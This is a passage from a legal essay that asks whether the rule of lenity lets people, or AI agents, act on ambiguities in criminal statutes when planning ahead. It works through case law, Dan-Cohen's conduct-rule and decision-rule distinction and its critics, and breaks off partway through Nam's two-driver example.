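# The rule of lenity: an instruction to judges or a guide for people and AI agents planning ahead?

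## What the rule of lenity does and when courts apply it

Under the rule of lenity, a court resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Lawyers also call it the strict construction of penal statutes. *Unified Approach to Lenity* (Shadgett, 2022) cites scholars who trace it to thirteenth-century England, and Chief Justice John Marshall, in *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820), called it "perhaps not much less old than construction itself". It usually comes up after a prosecutor has charged a defendant with a crime, when the two sides disagree about whether the words of the statute cover what the defendant did.

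A person may also notice an ambiguity before acting. Suppose that in 2019 an employee with a valid password for a work database wants to look somebody up for private reasons, which the employer's policy forbids. A federal statute makes it a crime to intentionally exceed authorised access to certain computers and so obtain information. This could reasonably be read to cover anyone who uses a valid password for a forbidden purpose, or only people who get into files that are closed to them, and in 2019 federal judges were split between the two readings. The employee has heard of lenity and believes that a court must choose the narrower reading if it finds the statute ambiguous. Because the search is no crime on that reading, the employee concludes that it is allowed.

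Whether the employee may reason like that depends partly on whether lenity is a conduct rule, addressed to the public, or a decision rule, addressed to officials. The question matters more when the planner may be an AI agent, a system that plans and acts by itself and could search a whole criminal code for such openings. But the employee's first step is less certain than it looks, because judges turn to lenity only after trying other ways to interpret the statute, and they disagree about how much doubt must remain at that point.

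### The steps before lenity

Shadgett describes the modern method as a rigid two-step process. The court first decides, in the abstract, whether the statute is ambiguous. It applies lenity and takes the narrower reading only if it finds ambiguity.

Courts usually turn to lenity only after trying other ways to settle what a law means. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025), a guide by the research staff of the US Congress, sets out the usual order. A court starts with the disputed words and may stop there if their meaning is clear. If not, it looks at the neighbouring words, the words Congress left out, the headings and the provision's place in the statute. It also consults earlier decisions on the same text. It may ask what problem prompted Congress to act, read committee reports and floor statements for signs of what members intended,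 and weigh the practical effects of each reading. Judges give these tools different weights, and some won't use legislative history at all. If two plausible readings remain, the court adopts the one that favours the defendant. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in *Callanan v. United States* (1961) that lenity comes in "at the end of the process of interpreting what Congress has expressed".

Judges use "ambiguous" in a narrower sense than other readers of a statute do. In *State v. Thonesavanh* (2017), the Minnesota Supreme Court had to decide whether a man who got into a car and locked the doors, without driving it anywhere, had taken it. The word "take" could be read either way. The court read it alongside related provisions, concluded that temporary control of the car was enough, and rejected the idea that a defendant wins whenever a criminal statute is ambiguous.

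The case on the computer statute came out the other way, but lenity did not decide it either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had violated department policy by searching a law-enforcement database for a private purpose. The Supreme Court held, mainly on text and structure, that the crime is accessing information or areas that are off limits to the user, such as a password-protected folder. It added that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who read personal email at work. The hypothetical employee therefore guessed the outcome correctly, but for the wrong reason.

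That is fairly typical. The Supreme Court narrows federal criminal statutes so often that one appellate judge, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called it "nearly an annual event", but it usually does so by interpreting the particular words of the statute. It less often rests the result openly on lenity, as it did in *United States v. Santos* (2008). The federal money-laundering statute covered the "proceeds" of certain crimes. Congress had not defined the word, which could mean everything a criminal business takes in or only the profit left after expenses. A plurality of the justices (the largest group on the winning side, but short of a majority) found the two meanings equally plausible and chose "profits", because that reading always favours the defendant.

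### Is an aircraft a motor vehicle?

The standard teaching case is the Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle knew an aeroplane was stolen and had it moved from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma. The National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919 punished anyone who knowingly transported a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. Congress listed cars, trucks, motor wagons and motor cycles as motor vehicles, then added the catch-all "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The trial court sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine, and the court of appeals affirmed.

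The government's reading was plausible, since an aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, granted that "vehicle" can mean a conveyance on land, water or air, and that Congress had sometimes used it that way, as in the Tariff Act of 1922. But he gave several reasons to limit the word to land vehicles here. That is its everyday meaning, and Congress had listed cars, trucks, wagons and motor cycles before the catch-all phrase. Other federal statutes tied "vehicle" to land, and the Tariff Act of 1930 expressly excluded aircraft. Aeroplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody mentioned them in the committee reports or the debates. Congress had also borrowed its phrasing from older state traffic laws, which Holmes took to cover only land vehicles.

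Having got that far, Holmes turned to a principle:

> Although it is not likely that a criminal will carefully consider the text

before murdering or stealing, he wrote, it is reasonable to give the world fair warning, in language the common world will understand, of what the law will do if somebody crosses a certain line. Judges should not stretch the Act to aircraft because a similar policy seems to apply, or because Congress would probably have used broader words if it had thought of the matter. The Court reversed the conviction.

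Holmes never used the word "lenity", and one can fairly read the opinion as finding no real ambiguity by the end. Lawyers still treat it as a lenity case because of its closing passage. The remark there about criminals bears directly on the employee at the database. Holmes conceded that the typical offender does not read the statute, but still wanted the law to draw clear lines. He was not thinking about someone who reads the statute closely to find out what it does not cover.

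### Why courts have the rule

Judges and scholars usually give three reasons for lenity. The first is that people deserve fair notice, so the state should punish them only for acts it has warned them about in words they can understand. The second is that only the legislature may define crimes, so a judge who stretches an unclear statute takes a power that belongs to elected representatives. The third is a preference for liberty, which means courts should resolve doubt in favor of the person facing prison.

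*Wiltberger* illustrates the second reason. The defendant had killed a man aboard an American ship on the Tigris, a river in China, and Congress had made manslaughter a federal crime on the "high seas". The government argued that Congress could not have meant to leave such killings unpunished just because they happened on a river. According to Harawa's *Reviving lenity*, Marshall admitted the force of this argument but rejected it, because it was up to Congress to extend the statute to rivers. His reasoning did not depend on whether the defendant knew what the statute covered. Johnson (2025) builds on the same reason in *Major-Questions Lenity*. He compares lenity with the newer major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over an important question of policy, and he finds a similar rationale emerging in some of the Supreme Court's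 recent narrow readings of criminal statutes.

### How much doubt is enough

According to Harawa, for most of the Supreme Court's history lenity applied whenever a reasonable doubt about what a statute covers remained after judges had used the ordinary tools of interpretation. Then in *Huddleston v. United States* (1974) the Court said, with little explanation, that the rule was reserved for a "grievous ambiguity or uncertainty". It has never said clearly what makes an ambiguity grievous. Harawa reports that every federal court of appeals has since applied both standards, and that the full Fifth Circuit recently observed that the Supreme Court does not appear to have chosen between them.

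Courts don't put numbers on this, but an invented one shows how the two standards differ. If a judge has used every tool of interpretation and thinks the broad reading is 65 per cent likely to be right, the remaining 35 per cent is surely a reasonable doubt, so the defendant wins on the older standard. On the "grievous" standard the defendant probably loses, because the judge can still identify a best reading.

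The justices debated this in *Wooden v. United States* (2022). William Dale Wooden had burgled ten storage units in a single episode, years before police found him with a gun he could not legally own. The Armed Career Criminal Act sets a fifteen-year minimum sentence for illegal gun possession by someone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies committed on different "occasions". The justices agreed that the ten burglaries happened on one occasion, by a vote that SCOTUSblog's *Wooden v. United States* page gives as 9–0. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court did not use lenity to reach that result.

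Justice Neil Gorsuch thought it should have. In a concurrence quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that the Act gives judges little guidance, so reasonable doubts will arise often, and "they should be resolved in favor of liberty". Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed in his own concurrence, excerpted by SCOTUSblog, writing that lenity "rarely if ever plays a role" because judges can often solve even hard interpretive puzzles. Gorsuch answered that the talk of grievous ambiguity was a recent innovation and not a sound reason to restrict such an old rule.

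They also differed about the order of the steps. Gorsuch would turn to lenity before looking at legislative history or purpose, according to *On Lenity*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*, whereas Kavanaugh would turn to it last. The order may matter as much as the threshold, because each extra tool gives the court another chance to resolve the doubt, and the court may well resolve it against the defendant.

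Decisions since then lean somewhat towards Gorsuch's view without settling the question. In *Hewitt v. United States* (June 2025), the Court held 5–4 that the lighter penalties of the First Step Act, a 2018 sentencing reform, apply to defendants whose old sentences a court has thrown out. *The Future of Criminal Statutory Interpretation*, a commentary in the University of Miami's law review, treats Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's majority opinion as a turn towards Gorsuch's push to take lenity more seriously.

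In January 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Barrett v. United States* (2026) that one fatal shooting could not lead to two convictions under two overlapping gun provisions. Jackson, again writing for the Court, relied on a presumption that Congress does not ordinarily punish the same offence twice. She would set that presumption aside only if text, structure and history made the Court "certain" that Congress wanted otherwise, which is a far more demanding test than asking which reading is more likely. Gorsuch had suggested at the argument that the presumption might follow from lenity, but Cooke, who covered the hearing for SCOTUSblog, noted that no other justice took up the idea.

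The next test may be *Beaird v. United States*, which the Court took for its 2026–27 term. Kendrick Beaird pleaded guilty to illegal gun possession, and the trial court raised his sentencing range because his pistol had a seventeen-round magazine. The federal Sentencing Guidelines provide for an increase for a "large capacity magazine" but do not define the term, and the trial court deferred to the definition in the Sentencing Commission's own commentary. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Lenity After Loper Bright* (2026), which advocates for Beaird's side, argues that such doubt should be resolved in favor of the defendant, not the agency. As of 9 November, the Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* (2026) listed no opinion in *Beaird*.

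The inference that a court must take the milder of two reasonable readings nearly holds under Gorsuch's version of the rule but mostly fails under Kavanaugh's. This is awkward for the employee, because nobody can tell in advance which version a given panel of judges will use.

### States that have changed the rule

Some state legislatures have told judges not to construe criminal statutes strictly. Since 1872, California's Penal Code has rejected the common-law rule and directed courts to read its provisions according to "the fair import of their terms", with a view to the code's objects and to justice. New York has a similar provision. Under such a statute, a judge facing two readings asks which one better fits the words and purpose of the law, and need not choose the milder one. California's Supreme Court has said, however, that it will still break a true tie in the defendant's favour.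 Florida and Ohio instead wrote lenity into their codes. The Florida legislature instructed courts to construe language open to differing constructions "most favorably to the accused". The same plan, relying on the same ambiguous words, can therefore be riskier in one state than in another.

### After the act, and for the next case

Courts apply lenity when they decide a dispute about an act that has already happened. Van Buren won in 2021, but only after a jury had convicted him and a judge had sentenced him to eighteen months in prison. McBoyle lost in two courts before he won in a third. A planner who correctly predicts the final ruling may still go through arrest, trial and appeal to get it. If the prediction is wrong, the planner can't go back and choose differently, because courts normally treat their interpretation as what the statute always meant and so apply it to acts already done.

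Once a high court has interpreted a statute, its reading binds the lower courts, and people who consult the statute later can look up the answer. After *Van Buren*, an employee with a valid password could find out how the federal computer statute applies to their access without needing lenity.

The legislature can then change the law. Congress added aircraft to the vehicle-theft law in 1945, and in 2009, a year after *Santos*, it defined "proceeds" to include gross receipts. In 1547, the English Parliament withdrew a milder penalty for first offenders from people convicted of stealing "Horses, Geldings or Mares". Because the act used the plural, judges held that it did not apply to the theft of a single horse. Parliament passed a new act the following year to cover such thefts.

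## Rules for the public and rules for officials

Courts apply lenity after somebody has acted, but the employee at the database is still deciding what to do. A decision rule guides how officials decide cases, and it might not settle what anyone is allowed to do beforehand, which is the role of conduct rules.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew the distinction in a note at the end of *Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), using theft as his example. One law is "Let no man steal". Another, addressed to judges, is "Let the judge cause whoever is convicted of stealing to be hanged". Bentham insisted that these are two separate laws because they command different acts from different people.

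He also thought they were closely tied. Anyone who hears that judges hang thieves will gather that they must not steal, and Bentham expected the threat to work better than the bare command. He even wondered whether lawmakers could do without the command. Where a punishment follows, he wrote, the plain prohibition "might be spared altogether". Perhaps a whole legal code could consist of penal laws, if those laws did not need so much explaining. (A judge who has to hang thieves must know, for instance, what makes a thing somebody's property.)

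### A fine and a tax

Modern discussion of the subject starts from Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), a law review article that disagrees with the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, among others. Kelsen held that all law consists of directives to officials, not to the public. His example was a provision that one shall not steal and that whoever steals shall be punished. He thought the first half superfluous because the second already contains it, and called the second half "the only genuine legal norm".

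The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected in 1961 that Kelsen's view erases the difference between a fine and a tax. Suppose a city has its officials collect $50 from anyone who leaves a car on a certain street overnight. The instruction to the officials is the same whether the $50 is a penalty or a parking fee, but a driver who wants to do right by the city needs to know which it is. The driver can park with a clear conscience if it is a fee, but has broken a rule if it is a fine, even after paying. Hart argued that a fine presupposes a rule meant to guide ordinary citizens, and Kelsen's theory has no place for such a rule.

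The employee at the database is in much the same position as a driver who knows only the amount. Even if the employee could predict perfectly what the judges will do, he or she would still not know whether the search is allowed.

The opposite mistake is to treat all law as commands to the public, which courts then simply "apply". Dan-Cohen points out that a judge who sentences a thief is following a separate rule from the one against stealing, which can be followed only by not stealing. The judge's rule is roughly that a judge should punish a defendant if there is a conduct rule against stealing and the defendant broke it. This second rule could be more complicated, since lawmakers could want judges to punish only some breaches of a conduct rule. According to Dan-Cohen, whether judges should punish every breach or only some depends on the policies and values at stake, not on logic.

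### Two sealed chambers

To separate the two sets of rules, Dan-Cohen imagines a universe with two groups of people, the general public and officials who make decisions about the public. Each group sits in its own soundproof chamber, a condition he calls acoustic separation. Lawmakers in this universe have to send two sets of messages. The public receives conduct rules, which depend on how lawmakers want people to behave, and officials receive decision rules, which depend on what decisions lawmakers want them to make.

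This lets him classify a real rule by imagining it in the sealed world and asking whether lawmakers, given the policies behind the law, would send it to the public, the officials or both. A rule can therefore be a conduct rule, a decision rule or both. Its wording doesn't settle which it is. A statute under which "whoever steals shall be imprisoned" reads like an instruction to judges, but lawmakers would want the public to have it too.

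Dan-Cohen says in a footnote that the test's result depends on the values that the person applying it ascribes to the legal system. The legislature's actual intent may be a reason to ascribe a value to the system, but need not be. Two careful readers who disagree about a rule's purpose can therefore get different answers from the test, which will matter for lenity because judges give several reasons for having it. He also admits that the separation might be incomplete even in the imaginary world. People could infer the decision rules by watching who goes to prison. Officials are also members of the public when they are off duty, so he wonders, not very seriously, whether each chamber would need a device at the door to make people forget what they had heard in the other.

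In the real world, people learn how judges decide cases and take it into account when they act. Dan-Cohen calls this a conduct side effect of the decision rule. An influence on behaviour is only a side effect if lawmakers in the sealed world would not deliberately send that message to the public. Sometimes people who learn of the decision rule feel less bound by the prohibition, so the decision rule conflicts with the conduct rule. This could not happen if each group heard only its own messages.

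### Duress

Dan-Cohen's main example is duress, the defence of someone who commits a crime because another person threatens them. Courts generally require an immediate threat of death or serious injury and no reasonable way to escape it. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen opposed the defence because he thought that when the temptation to commit a crime is strongest, the law should speak "most clearly and emphatically to the contrary". Supporters of the defence reply that it is unfair to punish people for giving in to pressure when their judge might have given in too.

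Suppose a burglar threatens to break a warehouse clerk's legs unless the clerk hands over the keys. In the sealed world, the clerk has heard only that helping a burglar is a crime, and so has every legal reason to refuse. If the clerk gives in anyway, the judge has a separate instruction not to punish people who acted under such a threat. Lawmakers can therefore encourage people to resist crime as much as the law allows and still treat a frightened person fairly. In the real world, the clerk may have heard of duress, and may hand over the keys a little sooner because a judge would forgive it. Dan-Cohen concludes that duress is a decision rule only, which judges should apply but lawmakers would not want anyone to consider when deciding how to act.

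The defence of duress is well suited to being kept from the public because lawyers commonly see it as an excuse, which leaves the act wrong but spares the actor punishment. Necessity, the defence of someone who breaks the law to avoid a greater evil, usually counts as a justification, which makes the act permissible. Dan-Cohen would still keep some forms of it from the public, at least where people act in their own interest. This is harder to accept, because if breaking the law really is the lesser evil, lawmakers should want people to do it, and someone who has never heard of the defence may not dare.

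Singer (1986) makes the most detailed criticism in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, a direct reply to Dan-Cohen. Singer doubts that people under threat think about legal defences. He quotes Justice Holmes, who wrote in a self-defence case that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife". If that is right, the defence of duress has little influence on behaviour, and there is little reason to hide it from the public. But Singer grants that knowing the decision rules may well change what people do when there is no emergency, such as when they are unsure what the law is. The employee at the database faces no emergency and has time to think.

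### How much the public hears

Complete acoustic separation is imaginary, but Dan-Cohen thinks real societies have partial separation, which exists whenever a legal message is more likely to reach one group than the other. The law can then use selective transmission, sending different messages to officials and to the public. He expects to find it where the two groups are partly separated and where decision rules that differ from the conduct rules best serve the law's policies. In one of his examples, jurors can acquit a defendant because they think a law is unjust, but judges do not tell them they have this power.

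The saying that ignorance of the law is no excuse may be another example. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Conduct Rules and Decision Rules* (2003), an introduction for law students, explains how this could work. Lawmakers want people to find out what the law is, so the blunt saying makes a good conduct rule. They may also want judges to spare some defendants who were reasonably ignorant of it. A judge can serve both aims by repeating the saying in plain English and then acquitting the defendant on a technical ground that few people outside the legal profession will notice, namely that the crime requires a certain kind of knowledge.

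Dan-Cohen is offering an interpretation that makes sense of puzzling cases, not a causal theory that evidence could refute, so he does not claim to prove that the law works this way. He also does not suppose that anybody planned it. He borrows from Michel Foucault the idea of strategies without a strategist, which are patterns that look like tactics although no one devised them. He does not endorse the practice, and he says that pointing it out may serve as a warning.

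Singer tested Dan-Cohen's interpretation against the cases it was meant to explain. Dan-Cohen had listed nine exceptions to the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Singer found that some of them overlapped and that several rested on remarks the courts did not need for their decisions. One case, *Lambert v. California* (1957), did support Dan-Cohen. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the Los Angeles police as a felon, because she should have had the chance to show that she did not know of the duty. A year later, though, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man named Reyes, who would have been an obvious person to excuse if courts were quietly excusing ignorance. He had taken a short trip to Mexico without registering at the border, and his only relevant offence was possessing a small amount of marijuana fourteen years earlier,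 before Congress had created the duty to register.

### Vague statutes

The way courts treat vague statutes is better evidence of selective transmission. Suppose a city wants to stop people from sleeping in its parks and makes it a crime to "remain in a park at an unreasonable hour". Somebody who likes to jog at eleven at night reads the rule and runs elsewhere. According to Singer, Dan-Cohen calls this "safe-siding", avoiding anything a prohibition might cover. If the police arrest a jogger who does go in, the court can acquit by reading the ordinance more narrowly than the public does, as a ban on sleeping in the park.

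American courts can also strike down a criminal statute for being too vague. *Johnson Revised* (2024), an article on that doctrine, gives the two standard grounds, which are that the statute fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes or that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In Singer's account, Dan-Cohen pairs these with his two kinds of rule. Arbitrary enforcement is a fault in the decision rules, and courts can cure it by adopting a narrow reading that binds later officials. Lack of notice is a fault in the conduct rules, which courts can cure by convicting only people who acted with a guilty mind. A statute can therefore still sound vague to the public while judges have a fairly exact rule to apply. Dan-Cohen adds that decision rules work just as well "buried" in law libraries, since their audience is professional. That depends on nobody else reading the case law, but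 some AI systems have read it.

Singer finds this the strongest part of the argument but still doubts it. Courts often strike down vague laws, as the Supreme Court did with a vagrancy ordinance in *Papachristou v. Jacksonville* (1972). If judges wanted to keep the public unsure of what the law forbids, they would instead acquit the defendant and leave the vague wording in place to deter others.

A person facing an ambiguous prohibition is much like the jogger at the gate, because the rule can reasonably be read either to cover the planned act or not. People who know nothing about how courts read statutes will mostly stay out, while those who know that courts tend to read such prohibitions narrowly have less reason to. Nobody gains when a harmless jogger stays at home, and Singer similarly argues that rules that scare people in business away from hard but fair bargaining do economic damage.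 But weaker deterrence is a loss if the people who go in do something close to what the city was trying to prevent.

### The objection from publicity

Under the rule of law, people should be able to find out the rules by which the state will judge them. Selective transmission seems to plainly violate that principle, an objection Dan-Cohen addresses at the end of his article. Singer sets out Dan-Cohen's answers and disputes each of them.

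One answer is that the deception always works in the defendant's favour. Publicity matters most because it protects people from punishments they could not foresee. Here the public hears the harsher rule and the judge applies the milder one, so a defendant can complain only of "the frustration of an expectation of punishment". Singer replies that other people can complain. The victim may resent learning that the published penalty was never going to apply, and so may everyone who obeyed the strict version and gave up something the courts would have let them do.

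Dan-Cohen also argues that the conduct rules are, by definition, "all one needs to know in order to obey the law". Singer answers with the example of a king who publishes a single conduct rule, which is to do nothing that the judges will dislike. The king's subjects could stay out of prison by being timid enough, and the judges could be very lenient in private, yet hardly anyone would call this the rule of law. That seems right. A legal system has to show people what they are free to do as well as how to avoid punishment, and a deliberately overbroad prohibition fails at the first.

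The answer most relevant to planning ahead is that some defences "melt away as soon as one relies upon them". Someone who commits a crime only because they know of the defence usually cannot use it, so they lose nothing by not knowing of it. Dan-Cohen's evidence includes cases on prisoners who escaped because of threats. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), a California court allowed them a defence only under five strict conditions, including that they give themselves up as soon as they are safe. Dan-Cohen attributes this strictness to the close attention prisoners pay to legal rulings that affect them. Singer offers a simpler explanation, that prisoners can easily invent a threat nobody can check. He adds that courts had refused such prisoners any defence until about 1970, so the courts were becoming more generous to people who were certainly following their rulings.

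Singer also sees a problem of proof. A court can rarely tell whether a defendant relied on a defence or merely knew about it, so it may deny the defence to anyone who knew of it. He imagines a student threatening to kill a professor of criminal law unless she raises a grade. She knows about the duress defence because she teaches it. It would be absurd to convict her because of that knowledge when a professor of chemistry would go free.

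Secrecy is also hard to maintain. American courts publish their opinions, jurors must hear the decision rules to apply them, and career criminals learn more with each prosecution. Singer thinks the result would be a society of classes, in which officials, lawyers and experienced offenders know how lenient the law really is and everyone else obeys the strict version.

Judges themselves can leak the rule meant for officials. In *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court held that necessity did not excuse two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a companion for food. This was a stern conduct rule, but the Crown then spared the men from hanging. According to Singer, everybody expected this. Newspapers had predicted it, and the judges came into court without the black caps they customarily wore to pronounce a death sentence. Sailors may not have learned the stern rule anyway. The historian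 A.W.B. Simpson, whom Singer cites, found that most people thought the crime was the failure to draw lots, and that cannibalism after shipwrecks went on much as before.

A deeper objection is that the concealment manipulates the people it influences. Hart wrote of a "puzzled man" who wants to know what the law requires so that he can do it. Telling him about duress changes little, because he takes the prohibition itself as his reason not to help the burglar. Holmes, long before *McBoyle*, wrote of a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Concealment works on him because he fears a punishment that would not in fact follow. Officials who rely on that fear are manipulating him when they could have tried to persuade him that the prohibition deserves his obedience. When a law is foolish or oppressive, even a decent person may have good reason to ask, as the bad man does,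 what the penalty really is.

Dan-Cohen concludes that selective transmission is compatible with the rule of law, but he denies that this makes it legitimate. He says it only brings out moral dilemmas that the law cannot escape. Singer suspects that Dan-Cohen likes the practice more than he admits.

### The distinction without the secrecy

The objection from publicity is a strong argument against hiding decision rules, but it leaves open that such rules exist and that some rules the public can read are not for the public to act on. Robinson (1990), in *Rules of Conduct and Principles of Adjudication*, draws a very similar distinction without relying on concealment. Rules of conduct tell everyone beforehand what they can, must and must not do. Principles of adjudication guide prosecutors, juries and judges afterwards, when they assess how far a person who broke a rule deserves blame. Robinson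 complains that criminal law mixes the two, leaving the public unsure what the rules of conduct are. He wants to clear up this confusion, whereas Dan-Cohen describes a legal system that may benefit from it. In a later article, *Fair Notice and Fair Adjudication*, Robinson argues that courts should also apply the doctrines of legality differently depending on which of these functions a rule serves, a proposal that bears on lenity.

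Conduct rules and decision rules can both be addressed to officials. Steiker (1996), in *Counter-Revolution in Constitutional Criminal Procedure*, treats constitutional limits on searches as conduct rules for police officers, and the rules on what follows from an illegal search as decision rules for courts. An officer who learns that judges will admit the evidence from a certain kind of illegal search has learned something useful about trials, but the search is still illegal.

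Limitation periods are a more familiar example. Federal prosecutors in the United States generally have five years to bring charges, and a defendant charged later can have the case thrown out. The rule is public, and a thief whose theft goes undetected for that long can rely on it in court, even if the thief planned the theft with the deadline in mind. Yet nobody thinks Congress has given people permission to steal as long as they aren't found out for five years.

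## Which kind of rule lenity is

Dan-Cohen's test classifies a rule by whether lawmakers, given the policies behind it, would send it to the public's sealed chamber, the officials' chamber or both. Limitation periods are easy to classify because people mostly agree on what they are for. Lenity is harder because judges give three reasons for it, and each leads to a different answer.

Suppose the only thing wrong with convicting McBoyle was that the vehicle-theft statute had not warned him about aeroplanes. Lawmakers could fix that by telling judges to acquit anyone whose act the statute did not clearly cover. They would have no reason to tell the public. People would still hear that they must not take stolen vehicles across state lines, and lawmakers would be glad if some thieves understood this to include aircraft. On this view lenity is purely a decision rule and works like an excuse, because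 the judge acquits a defendant who still did wrong.

The separation of powers leads to a different answer. If only the legislature can create crimes, and its words do not clearly cover an act, then it has not made that act a crime, and a judge cannot do so for it. Lawmakers would send the same narrow prohibition to both chambers, because no wider one exists. As far as that statute is concerned, anyone may do the act.

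A preference for liberty suggests that lenity is both a decision rule and a conduct rule. An acquittal doesn't help the jogger who stays out of the park because the ordinance might apply. Lawmakers who want people to be free wherever the law is unclear would tell judges to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour and tell the public not to worry about doubtful cases. This goes further than the argument from the separation of powers. If lenity only settles what a statute means, the employee at the database acts lawfully only if the narrow reading is right, whereas a reasonable doubt about the reading is enough if lenity is also a message to the public.

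Lawyers often accept several of these reasons at once. Solan (1998), in *Law, language, and lenity*, says the rule serves both notice and the separation of powers. The two are also hard to separate. According to Hasnas (2026), the standard account in criminal law courses is that people get more notice when only the legislature can create crimes.

### Two kinds of legality

In *Fair Notice and Fair Adjudication* (2005), Robinson tries to separate the reasons. He writes about the principle of legality, the idea that there should be no crime and no punishment without law. The six doctrines he groups under it include strict construction and the bans on judge-made crimes, retroactive criminal laws and vague statutes.

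He argues that lawyers treat two principles as one here. Rules legality concerns how rules are announced before anyone acts. Its aims are fair notice and compliance, which includes not deterring people from harmless conduct. Adjudication legality concerns how officials judge violations afterwards. Its aims are to treat similar cases alike and to stop officials from abusing their discretion. Reserving the power to create crimes for the legislature seems to matter for both.

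Strict construction falls partly under each principle, and Robinson would have courts apply it differently depending on which part of the criminal law they are interpreting. Rules legality governs descriptions of the forbidden act and its circumstances, as well as justifications such as self-defence, because these tell people what they may do. Adjudication legality governs excuses and the requirements about the defendant's state of mind. So whether an aeroplane is a vehicle falls under rules legality, while whether a defendant must have known that the vehicle was stolen, or need only have suspected it, falls under adjudication legality.

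The employee's doubt is about what counts as exceeding authorised access, which is part of the forbidden act. On Robinson's scheme, it therefore concerns a rule for the public, as will most ambiguities that a planner would want to use. Courts can use this classification to decide which aims should count when they interpret the words, but it does not settle whether someone may act on the ambiguity before a court has interpreted them.

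### The rifle kit

The Supreme Court came close to classifying lenity in a tax case, *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992). Federal law taxes the making of short-barrelled rifles, which criminals like because they are easy to hide, but not long-barrelled ones. Thompson/Center sold a kit containing a pistol, a shoulder stock and a barrel extension. A customer could attach both parts to the pistol to make a long-barrelled rifle, or only the stock to make a short-barrelled one. The statute did not make clear whether selling the parts together counted as making a short-barrelled rifle.

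The company paid the tax and sued for a refund, so nobody was facing punishment. The Court applied lenity anyway, and the company won. The Court reasoned that the same words also define a crime, since anyone who fails to comply with that chapter of the tax code can go to prison for up to ten years.

In *Lenity and the Meaning of Statutes* (2022), Nam finds it surprising that a rule meant to protect people from punishment without warning was used in a civil tax case. That use makes sense only if lenity determines what the words mean, because a provision cannot mean one thing in a tax dispute and another in a prosecution. A footnote in the case describes lenity's purpose as to "help give authoritative meaning to statutory language". Justice John Paul Stevens dissented and would have kept lenity out of civil cases.

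The Court has since reasoned in the same way about immigration law. Seitz, in *The Rule of Lenity and Affirmative Defenses* (2024), cites *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), a deportation case about the phrase "crime of violence". The phrase also affects criminal sentences, so the meaning a court gives it in a deportation case will apply in prosecutions too. Seitz adds that a narrow reading can occasionally hurt a defendant, because someone who argues that a statute is unconstitutionally broad needs the court to read it broadly.

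If lenity only excused people from punishment, it could not have got Thompson/Center its tax back, because the company faced no punishment. American courts therefore treat lenity as settling what a statute means, whatever reasons they give for it.

The company also got a ruling on its reading without risking prosecution, by paying the tax first and then suing to get it back. Nam points out that few people could do the same, because they would have to notice the ambiguity and be able to afford the lawsuit. The employee at the database cannot use this method, because there is no tax to pay and reclaim.

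### Lenity as an excuse

Nam thinks courts are wrong to use lenity to decide what a word means. Most rules of interpretation help a judge find out what a text means, as a rule of grammar does. Lenity is meant to protect defendants who had no fair warning, and asking what would be fair to the accused doesn't show what a word means. Because the rule's purpose doesn't match its result, lenity sometimes does too much and sometimes too little.

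It does too much in cases like *Thompson/Center*. Tax shelters depend on gaps in the tax code, and a rule that resolves every gap in the taxpayer's favour makes them harder to police. (Part of Nam's complaint was that lenity displaced the deference courts gave to the tax authority's own readings. The Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference, in 2024, but the objection to using a rule about punishment in civil cases remains.)

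Nam invents a Bank Safety Act to show how lenity can do too little. The Act makes it a crime to start a fire within a hundred feet of a "bank", without specifying whether that means a riverbank or a financial bank. Defendant A lit a fire beside a financial bank and defendant B lit one beside a river. Neither had fair notice, but a court that has to pick one meaning must convict one of them, because neither meaning is narrower than the other. The court could declare the statute meaningless, but that would free defendant C, who lit a fire beside a financial bank on a riverbank and was guilty on either reading.

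Nam would solve both problems by making lenity an excuse, a defence like duress or insanity. The court would give the statute its best reading, for civil and criminal purposes alike. In a prosecution, it would then ask whether the law unambiguously made the defendant's act a crime, and acquit if it did not. A and B would be acquitted, but C would not. In a case like *Thompson/Center*, a company could use the excuse if it were prosecuted, but not if it were seeking a refund.

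The theory behind this comes from H.L.A. Hart, who thought excuses valuable because they let people choose to stay out of prison. Without a defence of duress, a gunman's whim could decide whether somebody went to jail. Unclear statutes create a similar problem, because a person can read the law, try to obey it and be punished anyway. Nam concludes that the state must leave ordinary citizens at least one safe path. Lenity can still justify acquitting someone who did wrong, such as McBoyle, who had moved a stolen aeroplane across state lines.

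The excuse is a proposal for reform. Nam says that judges would have to stop using lenity to interpret statutes and that legislatures would probably have to create the new defence. Neither the employee nor anyone who wants to criticise the employee can assume that lenity already works this way.

### Joe and Steve

Nam's most interesting argument for the change is about two drivers. A statute fines anyone who drives at a speed that is dangerous given the width of the road, the traffic and the usual rules of that road. Nam stipulates that on Birch Avenue, at ten on a Wednesday morning, driving becomes dangerous at 60 miles per hour and clearly dangerous at 70. People who read a statute picture only the clear cases, so they think of speeds of 70 and above.

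| What the statute prohibits | Speeds it covers | Speeds a reader pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Driving that is dangerous | From 60 mph | From 70 mph |
| Driving that is clearly dangerous | From 70 mph | From 80 mph |
| Driving that is clearly clearly dangerous | From 80 mph | From 90 mph |

Joe drives at 60, which is just fast enough to be dangerous, but it never occurs to him that it is. The court applies lenity and acquits him. It reads the statute as prohibiting only clearly dangerous driving, and that is what the statute means from then on.

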